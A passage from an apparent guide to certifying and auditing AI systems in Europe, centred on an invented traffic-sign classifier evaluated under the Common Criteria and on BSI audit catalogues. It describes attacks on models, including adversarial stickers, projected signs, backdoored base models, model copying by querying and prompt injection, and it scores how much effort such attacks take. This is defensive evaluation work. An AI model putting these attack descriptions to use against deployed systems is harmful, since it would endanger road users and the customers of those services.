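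CEN and CENELEC, which write most European standards, have been under pressure to hurry, and in October 2025 they announced an exceptional measure to speed up their work on AI (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If a draft gets a positive result in the public enquiry, they can publish it without the usual formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this path, any serious gap that a laboratory found in the draft last summer will be corrected only after publication. That could be acceptable if it produces a standard before December 2027, but an early certificate or declaration based on the first version would deserve some caution.

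Another draft, prEN 18286, covers the quality management that the AI Act requires of providers. In December 2025, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* page gave 31 January 2027 as the standard's publication date. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not necessarily mean that a company meets this standard, which was written specifically for the AI Act.

EN 304 223, a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Makers can use it now as a checklist, but it creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Commission publishes its reference for that purpose.

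In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would, among other things, speed up the writing of new certification schemes. A scheme for AI could use the shortcut in Article 42(2) of the AI Act but, like prEN 18282, it would need tests with clear verdicts. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) offers draft international guidance for developers of schemes, and its public enquiry runs until 3 November 2026.

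### The TÜV programme

The TÜV organisations' TÜV AI.Lab and experts from the member companies have developed a joint certification programme without waiting for that guidance. It goes into regular operation in 2027. According to ap Verlag, a German trade publisher, it offers three certificates, which customers can choose separately.

AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. For AI Risk Coverage, testers assess the risks of a system in its actual use, then review documents and visit the site to check how the provider limits those risks. AI Assurance adds technical tests of selected properties, such as robustness to unexpected inputs.

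Only AI Assurance includes tests of the system itself. An unexpected input could be a photograph taken in fog or a picture that an attacker has computed from the model's weights, which is a far harder test. The "selected properties" may or may not include resistance to the second kind. A buyer worried about attacks should ask which properties were tested, who selected them and how much effort the testers put into the attacks.

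Three partners tried out the procedures: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of the state of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege, which works in care counselling. The TÜV organisations call the pilot phase a success and are using the experience to revise their criteria. Outsiders can better judge its success once they can see how often a system failed and what its maker had to change.

In a forsa survey commissioned by the TÜV-Verband, 55% of 1,009 respondents most trusted independent testing organisations to check AI safety reliably, and 6% named the manufacturers. This suggests that the public will trust the certificates. However, the survey did not measure how good the tests are, and the companies that will sell them also helped to write the criteria.

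### Three cases

An AIC4 audit report is the best choice for a company that offers speech recognition as a cloud service. The company may update its model every few weeks, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. An auditor can instead check whether the company tests each update and controls access to the training data. The company needs a C5 attestation first, which makes the report expensive for a small provider without one. If a customer builds the service into a high-risk system, the AI Act also requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the customer needs. The audit report can provide some of that information, but the customer will probably have to run its own tests.

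The second case is a traffic-sign classifier that its maker delivers inside a car's firmware. Its legal position depends partly on its function. If the classifier only shows the speed limit on the dashboard as a convenience, it may not count as a safety component. If it helps to control the car's speed, a failure could endanger people, so the omnibus's definition covers it. Even then, the requirements apply to it through vehicle law rather than directly through Articles 15 and 43. The component maker therefore chooses a certificate mainly to convince the car maker.

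A Common Criteria certificate suits that purpose best, because the maker must state in the security target which product, attacks and conditions of use the claims cover. The evaluation would be a waste of money if the security target did not cover manipulated signs. Methods for evaluating models are immature, so the maker should agree the planned robustness tests with the laboratory and the BSI before signing the contract. If they cannot agree on a test, a separate technical report on robustness is less misleading than a certificate that leaves the model out. A classifier for skin lesions in a medical device would need a different approach, because the assessment under medical device law comes first. From August 2028, that assessment will include the AI requirements.

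The third case is a public authority that wants a language-model assistant to summarise incoming mail. This use is unlikely to be high-risk, so the authority is legally free to choose its evidence. It could ask the provider for an AIC4 report if the assistant runs in the cloud, and have its own installation assessed under AI Risk Coverage. The second step matters because much of the risk of prompt injection depends on what the authority allows the assistant to do, which the supplier's auditor would not normally know. An assistant that can only display a summary can mislead an official, but one that can also send e-mails could leak a citizen's file.

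If the authority later uses the same assistant to decide on benefit applications, the use becomes high-risk, and the authority may legally become the provider and have to carry out the conformity assessment itself. The original supplier would have to help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The authority should check for such a clause before it buys, because without the supplier's help it could hardly show that a model it did not train meets Article 15.

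## Defining the component and evaluating it under the Common Criteria

From here on, the example is an invented product, a classifier that sorts pictures of traffic signs into 43 classes, such as "stop" or "speed limit 60". Its maker bought a pretrained base model from a supplier and continued training it on its own labelled photographs. The maker provides the classifier to car manufacturers, who ship it in their firmware, and retrains it once a year.

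*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff et al., 2023) describes an audit of a very similar component, a small neural network trained on a public collection of German signs with the same 43 classes. The team, from the BSI, the car supplier ZF and the testing laboratory TÜViT, compared ten uses of AI in cars and chose traffic sign recognition. Lane keeping and the detection of other road users matter more for safety, but sign recognition took fewer resources to test and was easy to attack.

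### Drawing the boundary

In a car, a camera takes a picture, software prepares it, and a detector marks every region that might show a sign, a vehicle or a pedestrian. The classifier receives only the marked regions. Post-processing turns the classifier's output into something the rest of the car can use, such as a speed limit that has appeared in several consecutive frames. According to BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, the results can control steering, brakes and accelerator directly or pass through conventional software first.

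Alagarswamy and colleagues tested the classifier without the detector, because cars typically use one detector for all objects and pass each detected region to a specialised classifier. This is reasonable for a study, but a certificate limited to the classifier would not cover some attacks on the car. If a sticker makes the detector miss a stop sign, the car fails to recognise the sign because the classifier never receives an image of it. The classifier's certificate would still be correct, and the car manufacturer would have to notice that it did not cover the detector.

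Wallace Ruiz (2026), who leads technical cybersecurity work at the testing company DEKRA, draws a wider boundary in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*. He would evaluate the weights together with pre- and post-processing, interfaces, the software the model needs to run, and the mechanisms for secure updates and retraining. Most of this makes sense for the example. Pre-processing belongs inside the boundary because a change in how the software scales a picture can change the output even when the weights stay the same. Post-processing belongs there because it can catch errors, so one misread frame does little harm if the car acts only on a sign that the classifier has reported ten times in a row.

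The camera is a harder case because the component maker does not build it and each car manufacturer may choose a different one. The maker can leave the camera outside the evaluated component and state an assumption about it, such as a minimum resolution. But a printed sticker affects the classifier only through the camera's image, so the laboratory has to test with a camera that meets the assumption, and its result holds only for similar cameras.

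Retraining takes place on the maker's premises, not in the car, so under the Common Criteria it belongs to the development environment, which evaluators examine separately from the product. Each year's weights form a new version, which the maker should identify by both a number and a checksum of the weights file. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum recommended in June 2024 that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. The car's update system delivers the new weights. The maker can assume that this system is secure, but it is safer for the component itself to check a digital signature on the weights.

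### Intended use and attackers

Suppose the classifier reads German signs for an assistant that adjusts the car's speed within a range set by the driver, who remains responsible. This intended use determines how strict the evaluation must be. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, sorts hazards into four levels from A (lowest risk) to D, based on how often the situation occurs, how well the driver can control it and how severe the injuries could be. Alagarswamy and colleagues assumed that a sign classifier feeding an automatic speed control might fall under level A. In a car that drives itself through a traffic jam, where the driver need not watch the road, a misread sign would be harder to correct and the level could be higher.

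*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) gives a useful order for the next steps in a workflow that combines the two risk analyses car standards require, one for accidental hazards and one for deliberate threats. Both analyses start from the same description of the system and its surroundings. The analysts then identify hazards and threats, estimate the risks, and derive safety and security goals that they can compare.

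The advantage is that they have to estimate some harms only once. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of a 60 km/h limit read as 120, which could lead to dangerous speeding whether the cause is dirt or a sticker. They have to assess likelihood separately, because test drives can show how often dirt causes this error but not how often stickers will. That depends on whether somebody wants to cause the error and how much work it takes. Security evaluators therefore rate the effort an attack takes rather than its probability.

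The maker also has to list what an attacker might want to damage or steal. For this classifier, the main asset is the correct output. The weights are also an asset, because they are a trade secret and an attacker who has them can compute more effective stickers. The training photographs are another, because anyone who can alter them can influence next year's version.

Several kinds of attacker could target these assets. A passer-by can put a sticker on a sign but knows nothing about the model. A specialist can buy a used control unit, read out the firmware, compute a sticker pattern from the actual weights, and post it online for others to print. A dishonest employee or data supplier can plant a backdoor. A competitor may want a copy of the model but have no interest in causing accidents.

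Some hostile acts need no requirement. A vandal who removes a stop sign misleads human drivers as well, and no classifier can prevent that. A sticker computed to fool the classifier is worse in one respect, because the driver sees an ordinary sign with some litter on it and has no reason to intervene.

The component's boundary must be consistent with the threats it is evaluated against. The BSI describes attacks in which somebody projects a traffic sign onto a building or displays it on an electronic billboard. If the projection shows "100", then "100" is the correct classification of the image. Only a map, a second sensor or other knowledge of the surroundings can expose the sign as false. The component's maker must either include such a check inside the boundary or state that the car manufacturer has to provide it.

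### From a threat to a testable requirement

In January 2025 the BSI presented guidelines for this step to the UN's working party on automated and connected vehicles in Geneva. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the document as a BSI technical guideline titled *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) contains the rules for approving vehicles with regard to cybersecurity. Alagarswamy and colleagues had found that neither this regulation nor ISO 26262 considered the specific problems of AI, which gave the working party a reason to be interested in the guidelines.

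The guidelines build on work that the BSI began with ZF. According to the BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) page, the project aimed to develop generic requirements for AI in cars, along with test methods and tools. It produced 50 requirements, and according to the trade site B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up project was to help put such tests into practice. In the process described in the 2023 article, the auditors choose and justify the parameters for each requirement, describe the test or the documents they will examine, and then decide between "pass" and "fail".

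One requirement limits the damage under worst-case conditions. Alagarswamy and colleagues chose heavy rain as the worst case and an accuracy above 90% as the pass mark. When they added simulated rain to 2,580 pictures, the classifier got about 79% right and failed. It failed again when they replaced the rain with an evasion attack computed from the model's weights, and accuracy fell to about 21%.

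The procedure is sound, but its result depends mostly on the parameters. The team presents the 90% as an illustration and leaves real values to experts in the field. Average accuracy also hides the type of error, because reading 60 as 50 lowers it as much as reading 60 as 120. The article gives the permitted size of the attack as 0.3 without a unit. This could mean that every pixel may shift by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would visibly disturb the picture, or that the combined change over all pixels is limited to 0.3, which nobody would notice. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same classifier.

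Another of the 50 requirements is to explain the model's decisions. The team applied an explanation method to 60 pictures from each class. The parts that most influenced the decisions were mostly in the centre, where the sign is, so the classifier passed. This is some evidence that the model does not rely on the background, but little evidence that it has no backdoor, because a sticker that serves as a trigger is also in the centre. A third check was whether the training and test pictures were independent of each other. The auditors examined the data sets, their documentation and the code, and the classifier passed.

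Wallace Ruiz offers a template that forces the author to fill in the missing details. An attack of a named type, within a stated limit on the change to the input, must not push the error rate above a stated value. Requirements for the example classifier could look like this (all numbers are invented):

| Threat | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker makes the car read a higher speed limit | A printed sticker covering at most a tenth of the sign has this effect on no more than 2% of test approaches | Evaluators spend a fixed time designing stickers, print them and film the signs from a moving car |
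| Somebody replaces the weights in the firmware | The component rejects weights that lack the maker's signature or are older than the installed version | Evaluators alter the file and try to load an old version |
| A competitor copies the model by querying it | The component outputs the sign class but no scores, and accepts a limited number of pictures per minute | Evaluators examine the interface and try to exceed the limit |
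| The base model contains a backdoor | The maker records the model's origin and searches for triggers with a named method | Evaluators check the records and repeat the search |

Only the tests for replacing and copying the model give the yes-or-no results familiar from ordinary software. The sticker test gives a rate, which depends on how good the evaluators are at designing stickers. The backdoor test can show that someone searched competently for a trigger, but they may still have missed one.

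### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The maker puts all this into a security target. According to BSI's *IT security certification*, an older page on the procedure, this is the central document of every evaluation. It describes the product and its surroundings, the threats, the requirements and the level of scrutiny the maker seeks. A protection profile has the same structure, so makers of smartcard chips, for example, can adapt theirs, and buyers can compare the certificates. The maker of the traffic-sign classifier would probably have to write its security target from scratch. A competitor could then test against weaker stickers and obtain a similar-looking certificate.

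The Common Criteria distinguish functional requirements, which describe what the product must do, from assurance requirements, which determine what evidence the maker delivers and how closely the evaluators examine it. For example, a requirement that the product reject unsigned weights is functional, while a requirement that the maker document who may change the weights concerns assurance. The standard's catalogue of functional requirements covers protections such as access control and cryptography, but it has no requirement for recognising a sign under attack. The author therefore has to define one, which the standard permits as an extension. Wallace Ruiz counts such extensions among the gaps that still need filling, along with assurance requirements for retraining and adversarial testing.

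The Common Criteria group their assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level requires more documentation and deeper testing, but it does not mean that the product has more security functions. The maker has to hand over the detailed design and source code only from EAL4 upward, and the highest levels also require a formal model of the security rules. The BSI advises makers without a structured development process to begin at a lower level unless the product's purpose requires a higher one. It also notes that most of the cost goes to the laboratory and only a fraction to the BSI's own fees.

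The BSI and the laboratory help draft the security target before the maker and the laboratory sign the evaluation contract. The evaluators check whether the maker built the product correctly, from the design documents to the delivery procedure. They also try to break it, assuming an attacker of a certain strength. Where the criteria are ambiguous, the BSI publishes interpretations after consulting the laboratories.

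EUCC, which has replaced the national schemes for Common Criteria certificates, classifies products by the strength of the attacker they can withstand and assigns the assurance level accordingly. EAL4, for example, includes level 3 of the vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.3).

### Scoring an evasion attack

Evaluators measure the strength of an attacker with a points table in the *Common Evaluation Methodology*, the manual that accompanies the Common Criteria. They add up points for the time, skill, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires, and a higher total means a more demanding attack.

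Suppose an expert needs one month to look for a weakness, design a sticker that works and carry out the attack. He uses only public knowledge about the component, needs the car for less than a day, and works with an ordinary computer and printer. The table below compares his score with that of a later attacker who downloads a finished tool for making such stickers.

| Factor | Expert without the tool | Points | Attacker with the tool | Points |
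|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one month | 4 | Up to one week | 1 |
| Skill | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **11** | | **5** |

The methodology translates the total into the attack potential that the attacker needs, and from that follows the highest step of vulnerability analysis that the product can pass:

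| Total | Attack potential needed | Highest step the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | 5 |

With 11 points, the sticker does not prevent certification at step 2, which EUCC classes as "substantial", but it rules out step 3 and therefore the level "high". Once the tool is available, the total drops to 5 and the classifier fails every step, even though its weights have not changed. If a layman can use the tool to print a working sticker within a day, the total is 1. Attacks on models are likely to become easier in this way because researchers often publish their code with their results.

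The score also depends on what the attacker has to know. If he needed restricted information, such as design documents that the maker shares with car manufacturers under a confidentiality agreement, the table would add 3 points. The total would be 14, and the classifier could pass step 3. The maker can't claim these points for keeping its weights secret if an attacker can train a substitute model on public pictures of German signs and use it to design a sticker that also fools the original classifier. The evaluators have to try this route too, because an attacker will take the easiest one that works.

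The table does not define what counts as a successful attack. An attack on a smartcard either extracts the key or fails, but a sticker may work on 3% of approaches in the morning and 20% at dusk. The security target therefore has to set the success rate above which an attack counts as successful before the evaluators start counting points. With the invented limit of 2%, a sticker that works on 3% of approaches counts as a successful attack. With a limit of 5% it does not, and the evaluators would have nothing to score.

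### What carries over to a trained model

Much of the evaluation is the same for the classifier as for any other product. The evaluators can check the security target for gaps and contradictions. They can visit the maker, find out who may alter photographs or weights, and compare the checksum of the weights in the car with that of the version they tested. Signature checks, memory protection and interfaces are ordinary software, and ordinary tools will find many of their weaknesses.

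The design examination carries over only in part. At EAL4, evaluators use the detailed design and the source code to trace each security function to the parts of the program that provide it. For the sticker requirement, this trace ends at a file of millions of weights. The maker can instead document the training, including the settings and any manipulated pictures added to make the model more robust. This documentation is useful because it shows how the weights came about, but it doesn't show why they should withstand a new sticker.

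Functional testing has a similar limit. Evaluators can ask for test pictures of all 43 classes at various distances and in different weather, and check that none are missing. These pictures cover the conditions of use but not the attacks, since there is no complete list of possible stickers.

Evaluators can still use penetration testing on a classifier, but they have less information to start from. Public databases list known weaknesses in common software, whereas evaluators of a classifier have to adapt attacks from research articles about other models, so the result depends heavily on their skill. Smartcard evaluators solved a comparable problem with specialised methodologies that laboratories share. Wallace Ruiz sees the need for a catalogue of attack methods for AI. This may be the most urgent item on his list, because without a catalogue two laboratories could certify the same classifier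 after very different attacks.

He also suggests SESIP as an alternative. This evaluation standard for connected devices, maintained by the industry body GlobalPlatform, adapts Common Criteria ideas to smaller components. He argues that a full EUCC evaluation may be difficult for AI systems that keep changing, whereas SESIP can focus on one well-defined component in one configuration. The maker could also reuse existing certificates for parts such as the cryptographic library or the secure boot process. He proposes making the sticker requirement stricter with each level. Level 2 would use random changes or publicly available tools, level 3 would use the best known attacks for the type of product, and levels 4 and 5 would require formal or semi-formal arguments.

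These levels are easy to understand, but the lower end is weak. Random changes reveal little about what an attacker can do, so level 2 is useful only if the laboratory also uses the public tools. The highest levels may be unattainable, since a proof about small pixel changes does not extend to stickers. SESIP would also share EUCC's central difficulty with classifiers, which is that new weights make a new configuration. Wallace Ruiz himself lists extensions for model updates and retraining among the things still to consider.

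### Biometric products as a precedent

Of the products that the Common Criteria already cover, face and fingerprint recognition systems are the most similar to the traffic-sign classifier. The BSI has protection profiles for presentation attacks, in which somebody shows the sensor a forged fingerprint or a mask. As with road signs, the attacker manipulates a physical object in front of a sensor, and a learned model may classify what the sensor records. Evaluators can make forgeries from known materials, present them many times and count how often the device accepts them. The security target for the sticker requirement could follow this pattern, with a fixed set of sticker types, sizes and positions in place of the forgeries.

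Existing schemes for certifying biometric systems, including the Common Criteria, limit the rate at which a system accepts the wrong person and require measures against forgeries, but they do not fully cover attacks on the underlying model. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) reports this gap in its summary of a 2021 talk on biometrics at the BSI's yearly workshop on auditing AI. A device can have a very low false acceptance rate and detect silicone fingers reliably, and still accept an input that an attacker has computed to fool its neural network.

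The speaker proposed additional requirements to close this gap. Evaluators would test the model against computed inputs, check whether it relies on irrelevant features such as the background, and find out whether an attacker could copy it and prepare attacks on the copy. These checks would be just as useful for road signs, but the precedent suggests that adapting certification could take a long time. Biometrics had protection profiles, experienced laboratories and the narrow question of whether this is the right person, yet in 2022 its schemes still had to catch up with machine learning. A sign classifier has to choose among 43 possible answers, without existing protection profiles or experienced laboratories to build on.

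### The Certification Readiness Matrix

Berghoff and colleagues also tried to measure how fully AI systems in general could be audited, using a table called the Certification Readiness Matrix. Its rows are the phases of an AI system's life, together with the system's place in an organisation, in a use case and in the physical world. Its columns are seven technical aspects: security, safety, performance, robustness to natural variation, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell has a score from 0 (not auditable) to 10 (fully auditable), with colours from red to green. The white paper states that the matrix is a thinking aid and not a certification scheme.

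The scores came from ten talks at the workshop, on subjects including lane keeping, a skin-cancer app and biometrics. The authors scored each application, then took the highest score in each cell to show what was already possible in principle. They did not publish the individual scores, to avoid misunderstandings. Traceability, risk management and, in part, performance scored highest, because auditors can largely use established methods for them. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work, and the authors thought breakthroughs allowing full auditability were unlikely in the near future.

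Taking the maximum makes the scores look better than they would for any single product. One talk described a lane-keeping system whose control network has only 19 neurons, so researchers could identify the role of each in a driving decision. If that system earned a high score for interpretability, it raised the cell for all systems, including networks with millions of weights. The authors say the scores are rough estimates based on their own experience. They designed the matrix after the workshop, so the speakers did not know about it. The matrix's ranking of the aspects is believable because it fits the technical difficulties, but the scores are too rough for a buyer to read anything into the difference between a 4 and a 6.

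The plan was to write scoring rules for every cell within a year and then update the matrix. At an ENISA conference in June 2023, the BSI (2023) listed among its contributions technical guidelines for particular domains and uses, modular guidelines, and work on standards and regulation. In September 2025 the BSI's page on artificial intelligence still listed only the 2021 and 2022 white papers from the workshop series, so the planned rules may never have appeared. The work has moved to documents for particular uses, such as the automotive guidelines, and to a general audit framework called A5. In July 2026 the BSI opened a draft of A5 for comments, as usd's *A5* (2026) reports. For the sticker requirement, progress since 2022 is mainly a better procedure for writing it down. The maker, the laboratory and the BSI must still agree on the pass mark and the set of stickers.

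## Auditing an AI system against a BSI criteria catalogue

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of the traffic-sign classifier, whereas an audit against a criteria catalogue examines how the provider works. Suppose the classifier's maker also runs it as a cloud service, which map companies use to classify signs in photographs from their survey vehicles. These customers never see the weights or the training data, and the maker would not want each of them to send its own inspectors. Instead, one auditor inspects the provider and writes a report for all of them.

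Besides AIC4, the BSI has written a criteria catalogue for the financial sector and a draft of a general one, A5. The BSI bases the audit procedure on a standard that accountants already use.

### How the audit runs

ISAE 3000 (Revised) is an international standard for audits of anything other than past financial statements. The BSI chose it for the first edition of its cloud catalogue, the *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)*, and AIC4 audits can follow the same pattern.

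The provider first writes a system description, which explains what the service does, where its boundaries lie, which subcontractors contribute and which controls the staff carry out. A control is a measure that follows a fixed procedure and leaves a record, such as a rule that no new model goes into service until a second engineer has approved its test results.

The auditors first judge the design of the controls, meaning whether they would meet the criteria if everybody followed them. A rule that models need approval before going into service would fail this test if the engineer who trained a model could also approve it. The auditors then test whether staff follow the controls by interviewing people, watching them work, inspecting records and sometimes repeating a control themselves. For the approval rule, they can pick models from the log of all those that went into service and ask for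 the approval of each. Starting from the log matters because a folder of approvals would not include a model released without one.

Auditors usually check only a sample of cases. Suppose the maker's staff must review the log of access to the model weights every day, and in one year they skipped 18 days. If the auditors pick 25 days at random, they have about a 27% chance of missing all the skipped days, and the control will look perfect. With 60 days, the chance falls to about 4%. A customer who depends on a particular control should therefore ask how many cases the auditors examined.

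A type 1 report covers the design of the controls and whether they were in place on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period. *Audit Report* (2025), by the German audit firm HKKG, covers twelve months at the Aachen company Kisters, from July 2024 to June 2025. The type 2 report on the software company SEEBURGER, *Bescheinigung eines unabhängigen Wirtschaftsprüfers über die Prüfung nach ISAE 3000 Type 2* (2025), covers six months, from 11 June to 10 December 2025.

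A Type 2 audit provides little evidence about retraining if the provider retrains the model only once a year. A six-month audit period may include no retraining, in which case the auditors can judge only the written rules for it, and a twelve-month period gives them one case. The evidence is much stronger if the provider updates the model every week.

If the auditors find a release without approval, they record a deviation, often with the provider's explanation. They then decide whether the provider still met the criterion, perhaps because a later check would have stopped a bad model. An unqualified opinion means the provider met the criteria in all material respects, so the report can still contain deviations. In a qualified opinion, the auditors make an exception for particular criteria. They give an adverse opinion if the failures are too serious or widespread for a qualified opinion,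 and decline to give an opinion if they could not get enough evidence.

### Reading the report

Providers like to publish the opinion, which is the shortest part of the report. The hosting company centron did so in June 2026 with a notice titled *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026), which calls the attestation "unrestricted". This means that the auditors had no reservations, but the attestation still covers only the one cloud service they examined. Deviations, tests and subcontractors appear only in the full report, so a customer should ask for it, even if that means signing a confidentiality agreement.

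The first thing to check in an audit opinion is which service it covers. HKKG's *Audit opinion* (2025) on CloudFerro, a cloud provider in Warsaw, is type 2 and covers the infrastructure service (rented computing power and storage) from June 2023 to June 2024. HKKG's *Audit Opinion* (2026) on the same company is type 1 and covers the platform service, on which customers build and run their own software, as of 27 February 2026. A platform customer who receives only the older opinion has the more thorough kind of evidence, but about a different service.

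The customer should also check which dates the report covers. A customer who reads the Kisters report in spring 2026 learns nothing from it about the preceding nine months. Providers sometimes cover such a gap with a letter from their management, but the letter does not replace an audit. The customer should then check which edition of the catalogue and which set of criteria the auditors used. SEEBURGER's auditors, for example, used the basic criteria of C5:2020, and C5 has additional criteria for customers who need more protection.

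If the maker of the sign classifier rents its computers from a data-centre operator, it may exclude that operator's controls from the audit. A careful map company would then ask for the operator's own C5 report. The maker can also assign duties to its customers, such as protecting the keys they use to log in to the service. If a map company ignores these duties, the auditors' conclusions may not hold for its own use of the service.

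On its page *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the BSI advises customers to request AIC4 and C5 reports at the outset and then regularly, for instance once a year, and to analyse them in depth. This advice is sound because the BSI would not notice a poor AIC4 audit. Its staff accompany every product certification, but for AIC4 the provider chooses the audit firm and the BSI does not receive the report. The BSI only recommends what qualifications auditors should have, so it is worth finding out whether anyone on the audit team has worked with machine learning.

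### AIC4 and the cloud catalogue beneath it

The BSI published the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* in February 2021. Its website describes the criteria as a baseline that independent auditors can assess reliably. They cover seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. Providers use AIC4 voluntarily. The BSI considers an audit worthwhile if machine learning may affect the security of the service, or if customers need to know how the provider uses machine learning before they can judge their own risks.

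AIC4 contains only the criteria specific to AI and relies on C5 for the rest. For example, C5 criterion OIS-06 requires systematic risk management, and AIC4 criterion SR-02 requires the provider to include attacks on AI in that risk management. A customer therefore usually needs both reports. According to the BSI, auditors could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable cloud catalogue instead of C5.

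The next table shows what three parts of AIC4 require, with my own examples of evidence that could satisfy an auditor of the sign service.

| Criterion | What the provider must do | Evidence for the sign service |
|---|---|---|
| SR-02, security and robustness | Consider AI-specific attacks in its risk management | A dated risk analysis covering stickers, poisoned photographs and copying of the model, with a person responsible for each countermeasure |
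| DM-02, data management | Control access to the data | A list of everyone who can change training photographs, the approval for each, and proof that former employees have lost access |
| EX-01 and EX-02, explainability | Analyse whether customers need explanations and, if so, provide suitable ones | The analysis, the chosen measures and their known limits |

DM-02 is the closest to an ordinary security check, since an auditor can compare the access list with the staff list and find any former employee who can still log in. The quality of the photographs is a separate matter, for which the BSI has since written a catalogue called QUAIDAL. The explainability criteria leave much to the provider's judgement. A provider that concludes its customers need no explanations has little more to do, so the BSI wants the reasoning in the report, where customers can read it and disagree.

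The BSI treats robustness similarly because it considers it an open question how far robustness can be audited. The provider has to analyse the consequences of a lack of robustness and take measures against it. The audit report should then tell customers what kind of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and what its limits are. A map company should read this passage first. If it mentions only rain and blurred pictures, the provider has probably not tested the service against stickers.

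AIC4 does not cover whether the provider processes personal data lawfully, and it covers bias only where bias affects information security, because the BSI has no mandate to judge ethical questions.

AIC4 is also ageing. It focuses on image classification and language processing, and on methods such as random forests and deep neural networks. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was not a focus, although developers now commonly use it to train language models. AIC4 also predates the debate about prompt injection. An auditor who knows about prompt injection can still raise it under SR-02 as an AI-specific attack, but one who does not may accept a risk analysis that omits it.

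The BSI had planned to revise the catalogue but decided against it because international work on test criteria and methods was still changing quickly. Meanwhile, it has renewed C5 (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*, 2026). The new edition, published on 7 April 2026, has 168 criteria in 17 domains. New subjects include separating customers from one another, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and software bills of materials, which list a program's components. According to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, providers must also disclose which countries' laws apply to them and their parent companies.

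C5:2026 applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, so centron's auditors could still use the 2020 edition in June 2026. A provider whose audit begins in May 2027 can also use it, so customers may receive reports against the 2020 criteria well into 2028. AIC4 refers to the C5 criteria as they stood in 2020. Auditors who combine it with C5:2026 will have to check that each reference still points to the right requirement.

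The new edition does not make the C5 process cheaper for small providers, as heise online points out. In health care, German law requires a C5 attestation for cloud services, so small providers there cannot opt out. AIC4 has no comparable legal requirement, which may be one reason customers see C5 reports far more often.

### The finance catalogue

In June 2025 the BSI published the *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), which goes further into technical testing. It is in English because the BSI expects readers in banks and insurance companies across the EU. According to the consultancy d-fine, the project team derived almost 100 criteria in ten areas from real uses of AI in finance, existing standards and assessments of technical risks.

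The consultancy iason (2025) summarises the areas the catalogue covers. AI security and robustness includes evasion attacks, backdoors, model theft and unusual inputs, while ordinary IT security is a separate area. The others are monitoring, performance, governance, human oversight, fairness, transparency, data quality and management, and development. An audit starts with a questionnaire about the system and its risks, which determines the criteria that apply, so the catalogue can be used for very different systems. A bank can assess itself or hire an outside auditor, but a self-assessment gives a supervisor or customer much weaker evidence.

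Each entry combines a requirement with suitable test methods, guidance, possible tools, and references to laws and standards. The invented entry below follows that structure for a model that looks for fraud in card payments.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The model still detects fraud when fraudsters adapt their payments to avoid it |
| Check of documents | The auditor reads the bank's analysis of what fraudsters can change and what they know about the model |
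| Technical test | Testers take 1,000 payments that the model correctly flagged, change only what a fraudster controls, such as amount, time and shop, and count how many now pass |
| Tool | An open-source library of attacks, adapted to data in tables |
| Related rules | Article 15 of the AI Act; DORA, the EU's law on IT resilience in finance |

The technical test should let the attack alter only what a fraudster can change. A fraudster can split a payment of €900 into three smaller ones, but cannot change how long the victim has had the account. If the testers let the attack alter every field, they would find weaknesses that no fraudster can use, and if they let it alter only the amount, they would miss some that a fraudster can. The auditor also needs a limit on how many payments may pass. If 140 of the 1,000 pass, the bank might accept this for small payments that a second system checks,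 but reject it for transfers abroad.

In *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), published by the security company usd, the consultant Nicole Trebel notes that the catalogue prescribes no specific methods, thresholds or test processes, unlike some other security standards. The methods in the entries are suggestions, and a bank can choose others. She adds that the BSI describes meeting the criteria as only a "possible contribution" to compliance with the AI Act. The auditor Raphael Heinlein reports that audits of this kind are already under way in the financial sector. Stephan Neumann, who leads usd's penetration testers, praises the combination of auditing and technical testing. The company sells both services, but the praise seems justified, because an auditor who has to run an attack learns something about the model that a risk analysis cannot contain.

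usd recommends the catalogue to other industries as well, and the maker of the sign classifier could borrow from it. The areas of security, monitoring and data quality apply to road signs with few changes. The BSI published a second catalogue in the same year, for federal authorities that use generative models from outside suppliers.

### A5

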